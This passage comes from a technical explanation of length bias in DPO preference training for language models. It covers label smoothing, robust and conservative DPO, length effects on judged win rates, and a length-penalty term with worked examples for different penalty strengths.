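Label smoothing reduces the weights on both quality and length, and the quality weight shrinks by a slightly larger proportion. It moves every preference probability towards 50% but never past it, so an answer that loses because it is short still loses. Robust DPO strengthens both preferences, because it treats the annotators' consistent choices as firmer preferences that noise has weakened.

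The remaining weight on length is large enough to affect what the model writes. Compared with the reference model, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of an answer that is 100 tokens longer but no better by about 3 million, and conservative DPO multiplies them by about 200,000.

Searching for individual wrong labels does not solve length bias either, and may make it worse. Once a model favours length, the pairs with the highest loss are often those in which an annotator chose the shorter answer. Filtering out these pairs would remove the examples that could have corrected the bias. Reward models trained on the same biased labels would also tend to agree about length.

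Length can also distort the evaluation. The soft-label study includes each model's plans for two goals. Conservative DPO's plans had 3 and 6 steps, ordinary DPO's 6 and 8, and geometric DPO's 7 and 11, so the models with longer plans also had higher win rates. The judge was told to look for complete and informative plans, and the win rates did not control for length. Two examples are weak evidence, but conservative DPO's lower win rate may partly reflect shorter plans rather than worse ones.

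### A penalty on length

A developer can target length directly by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and α now sets the strength of this penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to DPO. Repeating the derivation of the DPO loss with the new objective gives

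$$L_{\text{length}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The added term acts as a length penalty despite its plus sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the preference, so the model needs a smaller margin of its own. When the preferred answer is shorter, the term is negative and the model has to learn a larger margin. This is a product of experts whose shortcut-only model scores answers only by length, so the developer drops the added term after training.

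In the example, α = 0.015 makes the added term 1.5 for a difference of 100 tokens, which accounts for all of the annotators' preference for length. The model then learns a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length, and a better but shorter answer wins 73% of the time instead of 38%. The penalty doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong, because it corrects the bias toward length that the errors share.

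Park and colleagues report that ordinary DPO strongly exploits length and that their penalty prevents this while keeping most of the improvement in quality. On summaries and dialogue, the penalty improved win rates by up to 20% when they controlled for length, even though their judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers.

The developer has to choose α for the penalty, but cannot tell from the preference labels how much of the annotators' liking for length is a bias. Some questions need long answers, and a longer answer may be better because it contains more. In the example, α = 0.005 removes too little of the bias, and a better but shorter answer only ties with a worse, longer one. At α = 0.03 the model learns a weight of −1.5 on length, which is as strong a bias as before but in favour of short answers, and a better answer that is 100 tokens longer wins only 38% of the time.
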